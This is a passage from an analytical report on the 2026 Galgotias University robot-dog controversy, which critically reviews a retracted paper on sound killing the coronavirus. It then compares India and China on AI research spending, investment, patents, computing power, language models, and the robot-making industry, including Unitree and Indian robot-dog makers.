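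The university also had close commercial ties to the news media. Goyal reports that it hosted the Republic Media Network's first youth summit in 2024 and launched a digital media degree with the India Today Group in 2025. These deals are legal and fairly common, but they gave the university considerable publicity that didn't depend on its research.

### The 2020 paper on sound and the coronavirus

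During the row over the robot, the first page of an old paper by Dharmendra Kumar of Galgotias University went viral. The *Journal of Molecular Pharmaceuticals and Regulatory Affairs* had published the paper, *Corona Virus Killed by Sound Vibrations Produced by Thali or Ghanti*, in which Kumar proposed that the noise of beating metal plates (thalis) and ringing bells (ghantis) could kill the virus. People across India had done both for five minutes on 22 March 2020, at Modi's request, as a show of solidarity.

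Jivan (2026) sets out Kumar's reasoning in *Thali, COVID and academic credibility*. Kumar cited work suggesting that vibrations at 60 gigahertz could inactivate a plant virus, focused ultrasound could treat cancer in the bones, and microwaves could kill influenza viruses. He concluded that plates and bells might do the same to the coronavirus. He did no experiment and did not measure the sound of a plate.

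The difference in frequency alone rules out the comparison. People cannot hear sounds above about 20,000 hertz, and 60 gigahertz is three million times higher. The laboratory treatments also delivered far more energy to a small target than a bell delivers to the air in a street. Jivan accepts that vibrations can damage viruses under the right conditions, which researchers do study, but the paper gave no reason to think a kitchen plate could create those conditions.

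Accounts differ on when the paper was retracted, and by whom. NDTV Profit reported on 20 February 2026 that the university had retracted it after the backlash. Others date the retraction to 2020, citing Soltani and Patini's article that year in *Scientometrics* on retracted COVID-19 papers. Jivan says only that it "now stands withdrawn". Journals, not universities, normally retract papers, so the journal may have withdrawn it in 2020 and the university may have publicly disowned it six years later. If so, critics were sharing a paper that had been retracted years earlier.

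Either way, the paper is weak evidence about the university as a whole. One staff member wrote it, and the university listed 581 teachers in engineering alone in its 2025 return to the education ministry. Jivan writes that many people regard the journal's publisher as predatory, meaning that it charges authors and barely reviews their work.

### Objections and better work

The Pioneer's *Galgotias and the AI Impact Summit Fiasco* treats the affair as a symptom of a wider change in Indian higher education. It rejects the registrar's objection that one person's wrongdoing should not count against the whole university. That objection is stronger when critics condemn a whole sector.

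Chettri and Chaudhary both published their articles before Neha Singh spoke, so the evidence about patents and citations doesn't depend on her remark. But nobody has directly linked those figures to the robot by showing that Orion featured in a patent application or a ranking return. The most likely connection is habit, since a publicity office used to presenting patent filings as innovation could easily have presented a purchased robot the same way.

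Critics also disagreed about whether the failure was one of communication or ethics. The CSR Journal's *The Robot Dog That Bit Back* defends having a communications professor talk about technology and blames the university for not briefing her properly. Deccan Herald's *The ethics deficit in higher education* says that presenting existing technology as original is an ethical breach and rejects the excuse of a communication lapse. The university's press release supports the second view because it did not mention Unitree.

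The university has some work of its own. Herald Globe's advertorial describes Project TACTO, a student project that makes touch-based tools to teach visually impaired people to code. It won a competition in Hong Kong in 2026 against teams from ten countries. The university promised money from a Rs 10 crore fund to TACTO and two other student ventures, including a farm robot called Agri Rover. TACTO would have been a better exhibit than Orion, if it was ready in time. The university's claim to have "supported" more than 135 start-ups is harder to assess, because support could range from investment to desk space.

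Its teaching record also seems to conflict with Majumdar's suggestion that such universities dupe "anxious and credulous students and families". It told NIRF that 770 of the 1,087 engineering students who graduated on time in 2023–24 found jobs through the university, at a median salary of Rs 4.95 lakh a year. The number of engineering PhDs it awarded rose from 10 to 52 in two years. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that many students got something for their fees.

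Newslaundry's *Galgotias* (2026) found "serious work" elsewhere at the expo but gave most of the credit to companies, so it says little about universities.

IIT Madras is a better counterexample. In Business Today's *'Most interesting intellectual cluster in India'* (2026), Sanjeev Sanyal, an economic adviser to Modi, praised its brain-mapping programme and an Indian-made marine engine under development. He also praised two companies linked to the institute, Agnikul Cosmos, which builds rockets, and ePlane, which is working on drone taxis. Sanyal is not a neutral judge, but the projects are real, and they count against Majumdar's claim that the IITs contribute to industry far more through their alumni than through their laboratories.

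IIT Madras has far more money for such work, with about $116 million in sponsored research funding, according to DORA. Galgotias University reported Rs 1.18 crore, or roughly $130,000, for sponsored engineering research in 2023–24, divided among 62 projects. That is about Rs 1.9 lakh per project, slightly less than the reported Indian price of one Go2.

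## India and China in AI investment and research

Several commentators treated the robot dog as a sign of how far India trails China in AI. The latest figures support that view on research spending, patents and advanced models. India does better on investment in AI companies and on the number of papers its researchers publish.

### What commentators concluded from the robot dog

In *India's AI Carnival*, an article for the weekly of the Communist Party of India (Marxist), Sinha (2026) called Galgotias University "an almost perfect symbol of India's wider technology strategy", meaning that both had plenty of publicity and little technical substance. Sinha argued that China was building the robots that other countries rebrand, and attributed its lead to state direction, long-term capital and industrial discipline rather than greater talent.

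East Post's *Pomp before power* called the robot "an inadvertent metaphor" for a country that uses other people's technology very well but has not yet shown it can build the most advanced systems itself. Signpost News, another small outlet, called the summit an "unintended billboard for Chinese robotics dominance". Samaj Weekly's *The Dog That Bit India's AI Ambitions* focused more on honesty, warning that India's potential would mean nothing in a culture that "rewards performance over truth".

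In Malaysia, The Star's *A bit late, but India joins the AI race* (2026) said the summit showed India's ambition but also its infrastructure bottlenecks and dependence on foreign technology. *The Robodog that exposed India's AI education crisis*, from the financial news site Invezz, blamed low research spending and a shortage of people who can supervise good AI research. Naveen Garg, head of computer science at IIT Delhi, told Invezz that China and the United States had put huge resources into "creating quality researchers" and that India had not.

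Similar views appear in ThePrint's *How China sees Delhi AI Summit* (2026), a survey of Chinese commentary by the researcher Sana Hashmi that does not mention the robot dog. The commentators it covers mostly saw the summit as a bid for visibility by a country that was not yet China's peer. One wrote that India lacked its own computing power, good data and sustained research.

StratNews Global disagreed with this use of the robot, arguing that the affair showed more about the internet's "appetite for exposure" than about the balance of technological power. The objection is fair, because Delft and Southampton also have Go2s, and that doesn't show that the Netherlands and Britain can't do research. The commentators may still be right about the gap, but they need other evidence for it.

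### Research and development

The broadest measure is R&D intensity, a country's total spending on research and development as a share of GDP. It covers drugs, cars and weapons as well as AI. In The Wire, Dev Chatterjee cites the Indian government's Economic Survey for 2025–26, which gives 0.64% for India and 2.43% for China. China's official figure for 2024 is nearly 2.7%.

The gap in money is much wider than the gap in these shares, because China also has the larger economy. Its GDP was roughly $19 trillion in 2025, and India's was roughly $4 trillion. The sum is:

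gap in money = (2.43 ÷ 0.64) × (19 ÷ 4) ≈ 3.8 × 4.75 ≈ 18

China therefore spends about 18 times as much as India on R&D, or about 20 times as much if China spends 2.7% of its GDP on R&D. These multiples overstate the difference in research because much of the money pays salaries, which are lower in India. Adjusted for local prices, China's economy is just over twice the size of India's, and the R&D gap falls to about nine times. But Indian laboratories pay world prices for AI chips and imported equipment, so the real gap is probably between nine and 20 times.

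India's figure dates from 2020–21, before the release of ChatGPT, and Indian companies may have spent more on AI research since then. But even if India had doubled its R&D intensity, China would still be spending nine times as much at market exchange rates. Indian companies' R&D spending may instead have fallen. Chatterjee cites a Business Standard report that it hit a ten-year low in the 2024–25 financial year, as most companies prioritised record payouts to shareholders.

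The two countries differ most in how much research their companies do. The Economic Survey attributes 41% of Indian R&D spending to business, against 77% in China. Other sources give 36% for India, which leaves out state-owned companies. Both Indian figures come from the same official statistics for 2020–21, in which private companies accounted for 36.4% of spending and state-owned companies for 4.4%. The 41% figure is the right one to compare with China's, which also includes state-owned companies.

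Multiplying each country's R&D intensity by its business share shows how much this matters:

| R&D spending as a share of GDP | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.26% | 1.87% |
| Government, universities and others | 0.38% | 0.56% |
| Total | 0.64% | 2.43% |

About 90% of the difference between the totals is in the first row. This fits Chatterjee's view that India has "a corporate problem" better than Garg's complaint that the government offers too few incentives. But the two explanations overlap, since a government can use taxes, grants and its own purchasing to get companies to do research.

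Invezz suggests how the national shortage might lead to something like Orion. If companies fund little university research, universities have to rely on fees and government money, and they favour things that are cheap to show and easy to count, such as new centres and AI degrees. This is plausible and matches what critics found in the patent figures, but it doesn't explain why the university left Unitree's name out of its press release, when including it would have cost nothing.

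### Private investment and Chinese state money

India's best result is in private AI investment. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts it at $4.09 billion for India and $12.41 billion for China in 2025. India came sixth in the world, just behind Canada and ahead of Germany, Israel and Japan.

The Secretariat's *Big Dreams, Small Budget* puts AI investment in 2024 at $1.16 billion for India, which ranked twelfth, and $9.3 billion for China. China attracted eight times as much as India that year and three times as much in 2025. As a share of GDP, India attracted more than China in 2025, at about 0.1% against 0.065%.

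These totals can change sharply from year to year, so one good year doesn't establish a trend. A single $1 billion funding round would make up a quarter of India's total, and Stanford HAI counted 28 rounds of more than $1 billion worldwide in 2025. Both countries are also far behind the United States, where private investors put in $285.9 billion, 23 times as much as in China and 70 times as much as in India.

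Reports sometimes don't distinguish single-year figures from long-run totals. The Business Today headline *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) could easily be read as giving one year's figures, but the numbers match Stanford HAI's totals for 2013 to 2025. China's total for the same period is $131.8 billion, 8.6 times India's $15.4 billion.

A more serious problem is that these comparisons leave out Chinese state money. China's central and local governments run "guidance funds", which invest public money for profit and to support industries the state wants to grow. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, which is more than all the private investment it records for China. Together, the two total about $316 billion.

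India has no government funding on this scale. The IndiaAI Mission's total budget is Rs 10,371 crore, or roughly $1.2 billion, over five years. Adding the guidance funds to China's total and the IndiaAI Mission to India's raises China's lead since 2013 from 8.6 times to about 19 times. The calculation is rough because the guidance-fund estimate starts 13 years earlier and ends two years sooner than the other investment figures, but it suggests that the three-to-one ratio for 2025 understates China's lead.

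Private investment figures also leave out what large companies spend on themselves, such as any profits Alibaba uses to train a model or build a data centre. Sinha puts Chinese spending on AI infrastructure at more than $125 billion in 2025, without giving a source. Half that amount would still be five times the private investment that Stanford HAI records for China that year.

### Papers, patents and software

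China and India have almost the same number of people, but China's economy is nearly five times as large. That difference alone could explain a Chinese lead of about five to one on a given measure. Stanford HAI has figures for both countries on several measures, and China's figure is more than five times India's on some and less than five times India's on others.

| Measure | Year | India | China | China's lead |
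|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly funded AI companies | 2025 | 108 | 161 | 1.5 times |
| Share of widely noticed AI projects on GitHub | 2025 | 5.2% | 11.0% | 2.1 times |
| Share of the world's AI papers | 2024 | 7.6% | 17.8% | 2.4 times |
| Papers among the year's 100 most cited | 2024 | 4 | 41 | 10 times |
| AI patents granted | 2024 | about 530 | about 98,000 | 185 times |

India does well on measures of activity. It published slightly more AI papers than the United States in 2024, although the database could not assign a country to 39% of the world's papers, so the order may be wrong. India also does reasonably well on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The figure in the table covers projects that at least ten users have marked with a star. It probably understates China's share, because many Chinese programmers use domestic sites instead.

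China published 2.4 times as many AI papers as India but had ten times as many among the 100 most cited, so a Chinese paper was about four times as likely to reach that list. India had only four papers on it, which is a very small number to draw conclusions from, and a paper with authors in several countries counts once for each country.

A larger sample shows a similar pattern, however. *India's AI Ambitions*, published by the Indian think tank IMPRI, uses data from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute on the most-cited 10% of papers. It finds that China produces several times as much AI research as India and that its lead is wider in highly cited work. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality in both countries.

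China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and India 0.4%. A difference in inventiveness is unlikely to explain all of this 185-fold gap. Patent offices apply different standards, and India's is slow, so many Indian AI inventions from the early 2020s are probably still waiting for a patent.

Many Chinese patents also seem to have little influence. Stanford HAI estimates that 44% of Chinese AI patents are never cited by a later patent, compared with 19% of American ones. The United States received only 12% of the grants in 2024 but accounts for 52% of all such citations since 2010. China accounts for 30%, much less than its share of patents. Stanford HAI groups India with the rest of the world, which accounts for about 2.5%.

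### Computing power

Researchers need large numbers of specialised chips called GPUs to train advanced AI models. The Indian government offers start-ups the use of 38,000 GPUs at a subsidised Rs 65 an hour, according to East Post. Invezz mentions about 18,000 already deployed, so the larger number may include chips that were not yet running.

East Post compares the 38,000 chips in the Indian government's scheme with China's total computing capacity, which was about 246 exaflops in mid-2024. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Because the Indian figure counts chips in one scheme and the Chinese figure measures the speed of a whole country's machines, comparing them requires a rough conversion. An Nvidia H100, a common high-end AI chip, runs at about a thousandth of an exaflop in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. If all 38,000 Indian chips were H100s, they would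 provide about 38 exaflops, less than a sixth of the Chinese figure.

This comparison could understate India's computing power relative to China's because it leaves out chips that Indian companies and universities own. It could also overstate it, since many of the subsidised chips are probably weaker than an H100, and the Chinese figure is more than two years old and may use a more demanding kind of arithmetic.

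Comparing the Indian scheme with a single leading company avoids most of these problems. *India's AI opportunity lies beyond the race for bigger models* (Prabhu and Mathur, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 GPUs. India's scheme has 38,000, which start-ups across the country have to share. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. India's GPUs would be about 0.2% of that total.

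Counts of data centres are less useful. Stanford HAI lists 449 in China and 153 in India, but warns that the counts ignore size. It also lists 529 in Germany, which does not mean that Germany has more computing power than China.

Chips alone would not close the gap. Invezz points out that students with good machines but no experienced supervisor tend to run experiments without learning how to judge the results. Garg wanted more graduates with a strong grounding in mathematics and computer science, and more people able to supervise research. According to Stanford data cited by Invezz, more AI specialists leave India than arrive, so the country loses some of the people who could supervise research.

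### Indian and Chinese language models

Sinha's main complaint about Indian AI was that India has no equivalent of DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi, three families of Chinese language models that compete with the best American ones. The models Indian groups launched at the summit are smaller. Sarvam AI's largest has 105 billion parameters, and BharatGen's Param2 has 17 billion. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion, and Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion.

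A model's size is a poor guide to its ability, however. According to Stanford HAI, Olmo 3.1 Think, an American model with 32 billion parameters, performs about as well on several tests as Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger. Olmo's developers achieved this by choosing and cleaning their training data carefully. An Indian laboratory could in principle do the same.

A better comparison would give Indian and Chinese models the same tests. The parts of Vaishnaw's post about India's sovereign models that news outlets quoted did not name a model or a test. East Post says China's DeepSeek-V3 "performed strongly on global benchmarks" although its developers had limited computing power. It calls BharatGen a welcome beginning but not yet a challenger, and Sinha calls Sarvam's work promising but "vastly outgunned". Neither gives a test score for an Indian model, so they do not show how large the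 gap is.

General tests would also not measure part of what the Indian models are meant to do. Param2 is meant for use in Indian languages, and a small model with good training data in Maithili or Santali might serve speakers of those languages better than a much larger Chinese one. Developers would have to show this with tests in those languages.

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a list of AI models notable for technical advances, historical importance or high citation rates, which allows a rough comparison between countries. Stanford HAI's chart from this list shows 50 American, 30 Chinese and five South Korean models for 2025. The chart covers only selected countries and India is not among them, but it includes several countries with one model each, so India probably had none or very few. The Chinese commentary that placed India behind South Korea therefore seems right about models,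 though India attracted more than twice as much private AI investment as South Korea in 2025.

These counts end before the summit, and India has released more models since. Lan (2026) writes in *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?* that India recently unveiled a series called Chariot-1 under the IndiaAI Mission, and calls it a milestone. The praise is notable because it appeared in Global Times, the Chinese state newspaper that had promoted the robot dog story on Weibo. The release also weakens Sinha's claim that the mission was mainly about subsidised computing and datasets rather than paying for Indian models.

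Most Indian AI companies do not train large models. East Post notes that they usually fine-tune existing open ones, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples so that it does a particular job better. This is useful and costs far less than training a large model. It is like buying a Go2 and writing an application for it, and it raises the same question of credit if a company presents the result as its own model.

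### The investment commitments at the summit

The Indian government said the investment commitments announced at the summit totaled about $250 billion. That is more than 60 times the private investment in Indian AI companies in 2025.

Most of this money is for data centres. Sinha lists two pledges that together come to $210 billion, or 84% of the total. Reliance Industries, the conglomerate run by Mukesh Ambani, promised about $110 billion over seven years for data centres suited to AI. Adani Group, another conglomerate, promised $100 billion over ten years for data centres powered by renewable energy. The share may be higher, since some of the remaining $40 billion is probably for data centres too.

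Both pledges are spread over many years. Reliance's works out at about $16 billion a year and Adani's at $10 billion. These are large sums for India, but together they would be only about a fifth of what Sinha says China spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. Either company could also struggle to carry out its pledge, or scale it back if demand disappoints.

Before the summit, Google had promised to invest $15 billion in India over five years and Microsoft $17.5 billion over four, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. ThePrint reports that Microsoft and Amazon together committed $52.5 billion to "AI infrastructure and operations" in India. That total overstates the AI investment, because Amazon's $35 billion also covers logistics, according to Stanford HAI's timeline.

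Critics disagree with the government more about who will benefit from the investment than about its size. Sinha calls the planned data centres "the Indian landing pad for American AI" because they will run on American chips and, Sinha expects, American models. The Hindi newspaper Patrika's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) asks whether India will own the technology or become a "digital back-office". Government policy gives this worry some support. The Wire's *India's AI vibrancy is real* describes a tax holiday, proposed in the 2026–27 budget, for foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from data centres in India.

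Sinha accepts that Indian developers need faster and cheaper computing and that new data centres in India could provide it. Whether they do depends on how much of the capacity Indian users can get, and at what price. A data centre that served only foreign customers would bring India construction work, some permanent jobs and higher demand for electricity and water, but would do little for Indian research.

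East Post also warns that foreign companies could move their money elsewhere if India's relations with the United States worsened. Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to President Trump, had already asked in public why Americans were paying for AI in India.

### The case for using AI instead of building it

Prabhu, a former government minister, and Mathur doubt the assumption behind the comparison with China, that India should be trying to build the same things. They write that there is "no enduring national advantage in being second at the same game", and suggest that India study how the human brain learns so much from so few examples on about 20 watts of power. A discovery there could make huge computing clusters much less important.

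Their proposal is only partly an alternative. They say India also needs computing infrastructure, chips and models of its own, and the brain research they propose is the kind of slow, basic work that India's R&D figures suggest it underfunds.

A more practical version of the argument is that India can gain a lot by applying AI that others have built. It has succeeded with this approach before. Aadhaar, its digital identity system, has enrolled more than a billion people, and UPI, its payment system, handles billions of transactions a month. AI services in health or farming could reach people through the same systems. M. Jagadesh Kumar, a former head of India's university regulator, told Invezz that Indian institutions were "rapidly becoming builders of AI", but his examples were mostly applications, such as a centre at IISc that works on healthcare. He and Garg may disagree more about what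 counts as building AI than about the facts.

The government prefers a measure that rewards this kind of breadth. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool combines many indicators into one score and ranks India third. Vaishnaw cited that rank at Davos when the head of the International Monetary Fund placed India in a second group of AI powers. East Post gives the scores as 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India. India's rank is an achievement and shows that the country is active in AI. But East Post attributes India's score mainly to talent, policy and the use of AI, so citing it doesn't answer critics who were talking about advanced models and computing power.

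Relying on other countries' models is a particular problem for India because its largest technology industry sells programmers' labour. The industry employs about 5.7 million people, and much of their work is routine coding, testing and maintenance, which AI can increasingly do. Tata Consultancy Services cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025, according to Sinha. At the summit, the company announced a partnership with OpenAI to help clients adopt the American company's AI, and its rival Infosys announced a similar partnership with Anthropic.

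So far the industry has lost few jobs overall, and its sales are still growing. Lan cites a net loss of 1,427 jobs in one quarter of the 2026 financial year, a tiny share of its workforce. Software exports rose by 8.2% to $221.4 billion in 2025–26. Lan worries that companies are passing much of this growth to shareholders instead of using it to prepare for AI. Chatterjee made the same complaint about Indian companies' spending on research.

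## Robot-making in India and China

Galgotias University could buy a robot dog for teaching because Unitree makes them cheaply. Indian companies also build robot dogs, and three of them raced theirs in Bengaluru in November 2026. But these companies have less funding than Unitree, and Indian robot makers in general rely on imported parts.

### Why Unitree's robot dogs are cheap

The cheapest Go2 costs about 2% as much as Boston Dynamics' Spot. Spot is a bigger machine built for industrial sites, which explains some of the difference, but Unitree also has several cost advantages.

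Unitree designs its most expensive parts itself. Each of the Go2's twelve joints needs a motor, a reducer (a set of gears that turns speed into force) and electronics to control them. Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut* (2026) lists all of these, along with the lidar, among the components that Unitree develops. A company that buys the joint parts also pays the supplier's profit on every joint. Xinhua's phrase "fully self-developed" doesn't apply to everything inside the robot, since the extra computer in the Go2 Edu comes from Nvidia.

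Other Chinese companies can also supply much of what Unitree doesn't make itself. Rajesh Kumar, a scientist at the Indian robot maker Addverb, told Outlook Business that China's advantage comes from a network of manufacturers that took many years to develop. Muhammed Azhar, a co-founder of the Indian robot maker Autobonics, said that circuit boards, for example, take longer to make in India and cost considerably more. The delay can matter as much as the price, because engineers usually need several versions of a board before a robot works properly.

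Volume lowers the price further because a robot maker can spread its design costs over more units. Suppose a hypothetical company spends $10 million designing a robot dog. If it sells 1,000, it has to recover $10,000 from each buyer, but if it sells 50,000, it needs only $200. At the smaller volume, it would lose money selling the robot for $1,600.

A large home market makes such volumes easier to reach. Chinese companies accounted for nearly 70% of the robot dogs sold worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese ministry figure cited by Xinhua. Outlook Business, citing Reuters, reports that Chinese government bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoid robots and related items in those six months, and that governments also provide subsidies and training sites. Most of that support is for humanoids, but a company like Unitree can apply what it learns about motors and balance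 to both kinds of robot.

Low prices are common in Chinese robotics. Mani (2025) writes in *Divergent Paths of Robotics Adoption in China and India* that Chinese factory robots often sell for 60% of the price of Japanese or German equivalents. Unitree therefore probably benefits from conditions that many Chinese robot makers share, as well as from its own engineering.

### Unitree's growth and share listing

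Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016. The company grew out of XDog, a robot dog Wang built as a student, which attracted an early investor, according to ThePrint. It now makes humanoids, robotic arms and larger robot dogs for industry.

Unitree has drawn the most attention for its humanoids. It shipped more than 5,500 of them in 2025, which Xinhua says was 32.4% of the world market and more than any other company. That share implies a world total of about 17,000. Outlook Business cites a Bank of America estimate of about 20,000, which would reduce Unitree's share to about 28%.

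Unitree's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 1.15 billion yuan (roughly $170 million), up 49% on the year before. ThePrint reported in March that the company expected to ship 20,000 humanoids in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2025. That target looks ambitious given the much slower growth in revenue, though Unitree may have cut its prices or planned to deliver most of the robots later in the year.

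Unitree listed on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies, on 19 August 2026. It sold a tenth of the company at 150.8 yuan a share, raising about 6.1 billion yuan ($900 million). Its shares closed 460% higher on the first day, valuing it at 341.77 billion yuan ($50.7 billion), according to *Unitree’s shares surge 460% on Shanghai market debut, validates China’s hard-tech path* (Liu and Zhang, 2026). In March, ThePrint had mentioned an expected valuation of $7 billion.

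The offer price was 219 times Unitree's annual earnings per share, and by the close investors were paying more than 1,200 times. That price makes sense only if profits grow enormously. It reflects investors' hopes for humanoids much more than the business of selling robot dogs to universities.

Wang was more cautious, warning that the industry's "ChatGPT moment" had yet to arrive, according to Hindustan Times' *Robot week in China* (2026). The phrase refers to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, when one program could suddenly handle a huge range of requests. Robots are still far better at movements engineers have prepared than at unfamiliar jobs. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. But Reuters found humanoids at a Chinese training centre slow and unreliable at basic tasks,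 Outlook Business reports.

The United States banned imports of new foreign-made robots in July 2026 over national security concerns, according to ChinaTechNews' *Unitree, China robot maker, surges in stock market debut amid AI boom* (2026). Losing American buyers would make other export markets, including India, more important to Unitree.

### Factory robots and the parts industry

The number of robots in a country's factories is an indirect guide to how easily its companies can build robot dogs. Both kinds of robot need motors, gears, sensors and control electronics. The makers of these parts have regular customers in a country that installs many factory robots, particularly if the robots are made there.

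China installs far more industrial robots than any other country. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that China installed 354,000 in 2025, 59% of the world total. India installed almost 10,500 and came sixth, behind Germany. The table combines these figures with older federation figures cited by Outlook Business and Mani, and with Mani's estimate of how many robots Indian companies supplied.

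| Measure | Year | India | China | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New industrial robots installed | 2025 | about 10,500 | 354,000 | 34 times |
| Industrial robots in use | 2024 | about 52,600 | 2.027 million | 39 times |
| Robots per 10,000 workers in the car industry | 2023 | 154 | 987 | 6 times |
| New robot arms from domestic makers | 2023 | about 600 | about 86,800 | 145 times |

Much of the 34-fold gap in installations comes from the size of China's factories and the mix of products they make. In the car industry, where both countries have used robots for years, China has about six times as many robots per worker as India.

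Mani gives three reasons why India uses fewer robots than China. China's wages have risen quickly and its workforce is ageing, so replacing workers with machines saves more money there than in India. China also has more of the large car and electronics factories that use robots heavily. And the Chinese government has made automation a national priority and subsidised both robot makers and buyers, while India's manufacturing incentives help robotics only indirectly. A factory owner who can hire workers cheaply may be right not to buy a robot, so India's low numbers aren't purely a failure.

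India's robot installations grew from a low base by an average of 27% a year between 2020 and 2025. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the federation expects growth of 5–10% a year in China until 2029. If India continued to grow at 27% and China grew at 7.5%, India would catch up in about 21 years. At India's 2025 growth rate of 15%, it would take about 52 years. Neither rate is likely to last that long, but the calculations show how far ahead China is.

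The gap is widest in making robots. Chinese companies supplied 55% of the industrial robots installed in China in 2025, down slightly from 57% in 2024 because foreign suppliers' sales grew faster. Mani estimates that Indian companies supplied 8.3% of the robot arms installed in India in 2023, up from 2.6% in 2018. This estimate is rough because Mani pieced it together from public information about individual companies. Even if the true number were three times as high, Chinese makers would have supplied nearly 50 times as many robot arms in China as Indian makers did in India.

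Kumar told Outlook Business that India had a manufacturing gap in volume, speed and suppliers, but not a "capability gap". This is fair if he means that Indian engineers know how to build robots. But he also described a "tremendous gap" in how quickly and how well companies in the two countries can build things. Late or unreliable robots are a problem for customers whether the engineers or their suppliers are at fault.

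### India's robot dogs

At least three Indian companies make their own robot dogs, and they raced them on 17 November 2026 at the Bengaluru Tech Summit, an annual event organised by the government of Karnataka. The robots ran one lap of a specially built track, according to Rediff's *Indian Quadruped Robots Showcase Advanced Capabilities At Bengaluru Tech Summit* (2026). *General Autonomy wins the race* (2026), a press release on Business Standard, gives the distance as 100 metres and calls the race India's first athletic showcase for robot dogs. Karnataka's chief minister, D.K. Shivakumar, started the race.

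Param, from the Bengaluru company General Autonomy, won with a top speed of 4.3 metres per second. The company designs robots mainly for defence and built Param for rough ground. It has also developed Taara, a humanoid designed to handle tools and climb stairs.

Dhav, from xTerra Robotics, must have come second, since Rediff puts the third company's robot last. Dhav is meant for industrial inspection and security patrols, and can map its surroundings in 3D and look for structural defects. xTerra started in 2023 and is based on the IIT Kanpur campus.

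Strider Robotics came third with the M3. The company started with support from the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. It first developed the robot for defence, and customers now use it for industrial monitoring. The M3 can carry more than the other two robots. This would be a disadvantage in a race if it made the robot heavier, but it could matter more to a customer who wants to mount equipment on it.

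Param's top speed is slightly higher than the 3.7 metres per second Unitree lists for the fastest Go2s in ordinary use, although ThePrint puts a Go2's maximum at 5 metres per second. An Indian robot dog can therefore move about as fast as the one on the university's stand. Industrial buyers would care more about how long the battery lasts, how often the robot breaks down and how much work it can do by itself, none of which a sprint tests.

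xTerra had already drawn attention at the AI Impact Summit in February. Millennium Post, in an article on Indian-made robots there, described another of the company's robot dogs, the SVAN-M2. xTerra is working with Larsen & Toubro, one of India's largest engineering companies, to bring it and similar robots to construction sites. A co-founder said the SVAN-M2's price was on a par with Chinese products "in the same class" and would become very competitive once the company made more of them.

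A robot for construction sites has to be tougher than one for a classroom, so the comparison is probably with the larger, more expensive models that Unitree sells for that kind of work, not with the Go2 Air. The co-founder's claim may well be true, but it does not mean that a university could have bought an Indian robot dog for the price of a Go2.

### Imported parts and funding

Reporters from CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, found two common problems at the Bengaluru summit, a shortage of funding and a reliance on imported components (*India showcases robotics ambitions at Bengaluru Tech Summit*, 2026). General Autonomy was one of the companies that mentioned funding, according to EconoTimes' *Indian Robotics Startups Pitch Industrial Uses at Bengaluru Summit* (2026). EconoTimes adds that CNA did not quantify the reliance on imports.

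Azhar told Outlook Business that almost 99% of Indian companies making humanoids depend on China or another country for parts. The 99% is one founder's rough estimate. Microcontrollers, the small chips that run individual functions such as a joint, come largely from China, and some camera technology comes from Japanese and German companies. Robot dogs need the same kinds of parts, so their makers probably buy many of them abroad too, but this doesn't show which parts of Param, Dhav or the M3 are foreign.

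Importing parts can make sense for a small company. Azhar said that buying ready-made components was often the only option such a company could afford. Designing a motor takes money and time, and a company that makes a few dozen robots would have to spread the cost over few sales. Indian makers need large sales to justify making their own parts, but winning those sales requires cheaper parts.

The army could provide some of those sales. CNA's *'Nobody is going to help us'* (2026) reports that border tensions and government support are pushing Indian drone and robotics companies towards defence work. It also cites experts who warn that military orders are unpredictable. A company can't easily hire staff or build a factory for an order that may not come. Foreign parts also particularly worry military customers if the supplier's government could block exports in a crisis.

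Kumar wants the government to reward companies for building large numbers of robots, so that dozens of companies can compete and some can fail, as in China. Azhar wants it to fund robot parts, such as sensors and actuators (the motors and gears that move the joints), and university research on them. India already pays manufacturers in 14 industries to produce more, and has paid out Rs 15,554 crore, or about $1.7 billion, under the electronics schemes. Azhar's proposal seems the better use of additional money, because cheaper parts would help every robot maker, whereas paying for finished robots could subsidise the assembly of Chinese components.

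Kumar also suggested that, instead of trying to overtake China, India could try to be the "first follower" and show in 2028 what China is showing in 2026. Param's speed suggests that this is realistic for building a robot that walks and runs well. Matching China on price and volume is much less realistic, because China's lead there comes from years of building factories.

### Where "Indian-made" begins

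Few complex products come entirely from one country, so an imported part alone doesn't make a robot foreign. The Go2 Edu has an Nvidia computer but is still a Chinese robot, because Unitree designed its body, motors and walking software and decided how everything fits together. By the same standard, a company in Bengaluru that designs a robot dog's legs and writes its balancing software has made an Indian robot, even if the chips are Chinese and the camera is Japanese.

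The motors are a harder case because they largely determine how strong and fast a robot dog can be and make up a big part of its cost. A company that buys them can still do original work on the legs and software, but it should probably describe the robot as "designed and assembled in India" and name the motors' origin if a customer asks. If it buys the whole body and adds an application, as Wipro says it did with TJ, only the application is Indian.

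Indian procurement rules avoid these judgements by measuring value. They come from the Public Procurement (Preference to Make in India) Order, which the government issued in 2017 and revised substantially in 2020. Its formula is:

local content = (price − imported content) ÷ price

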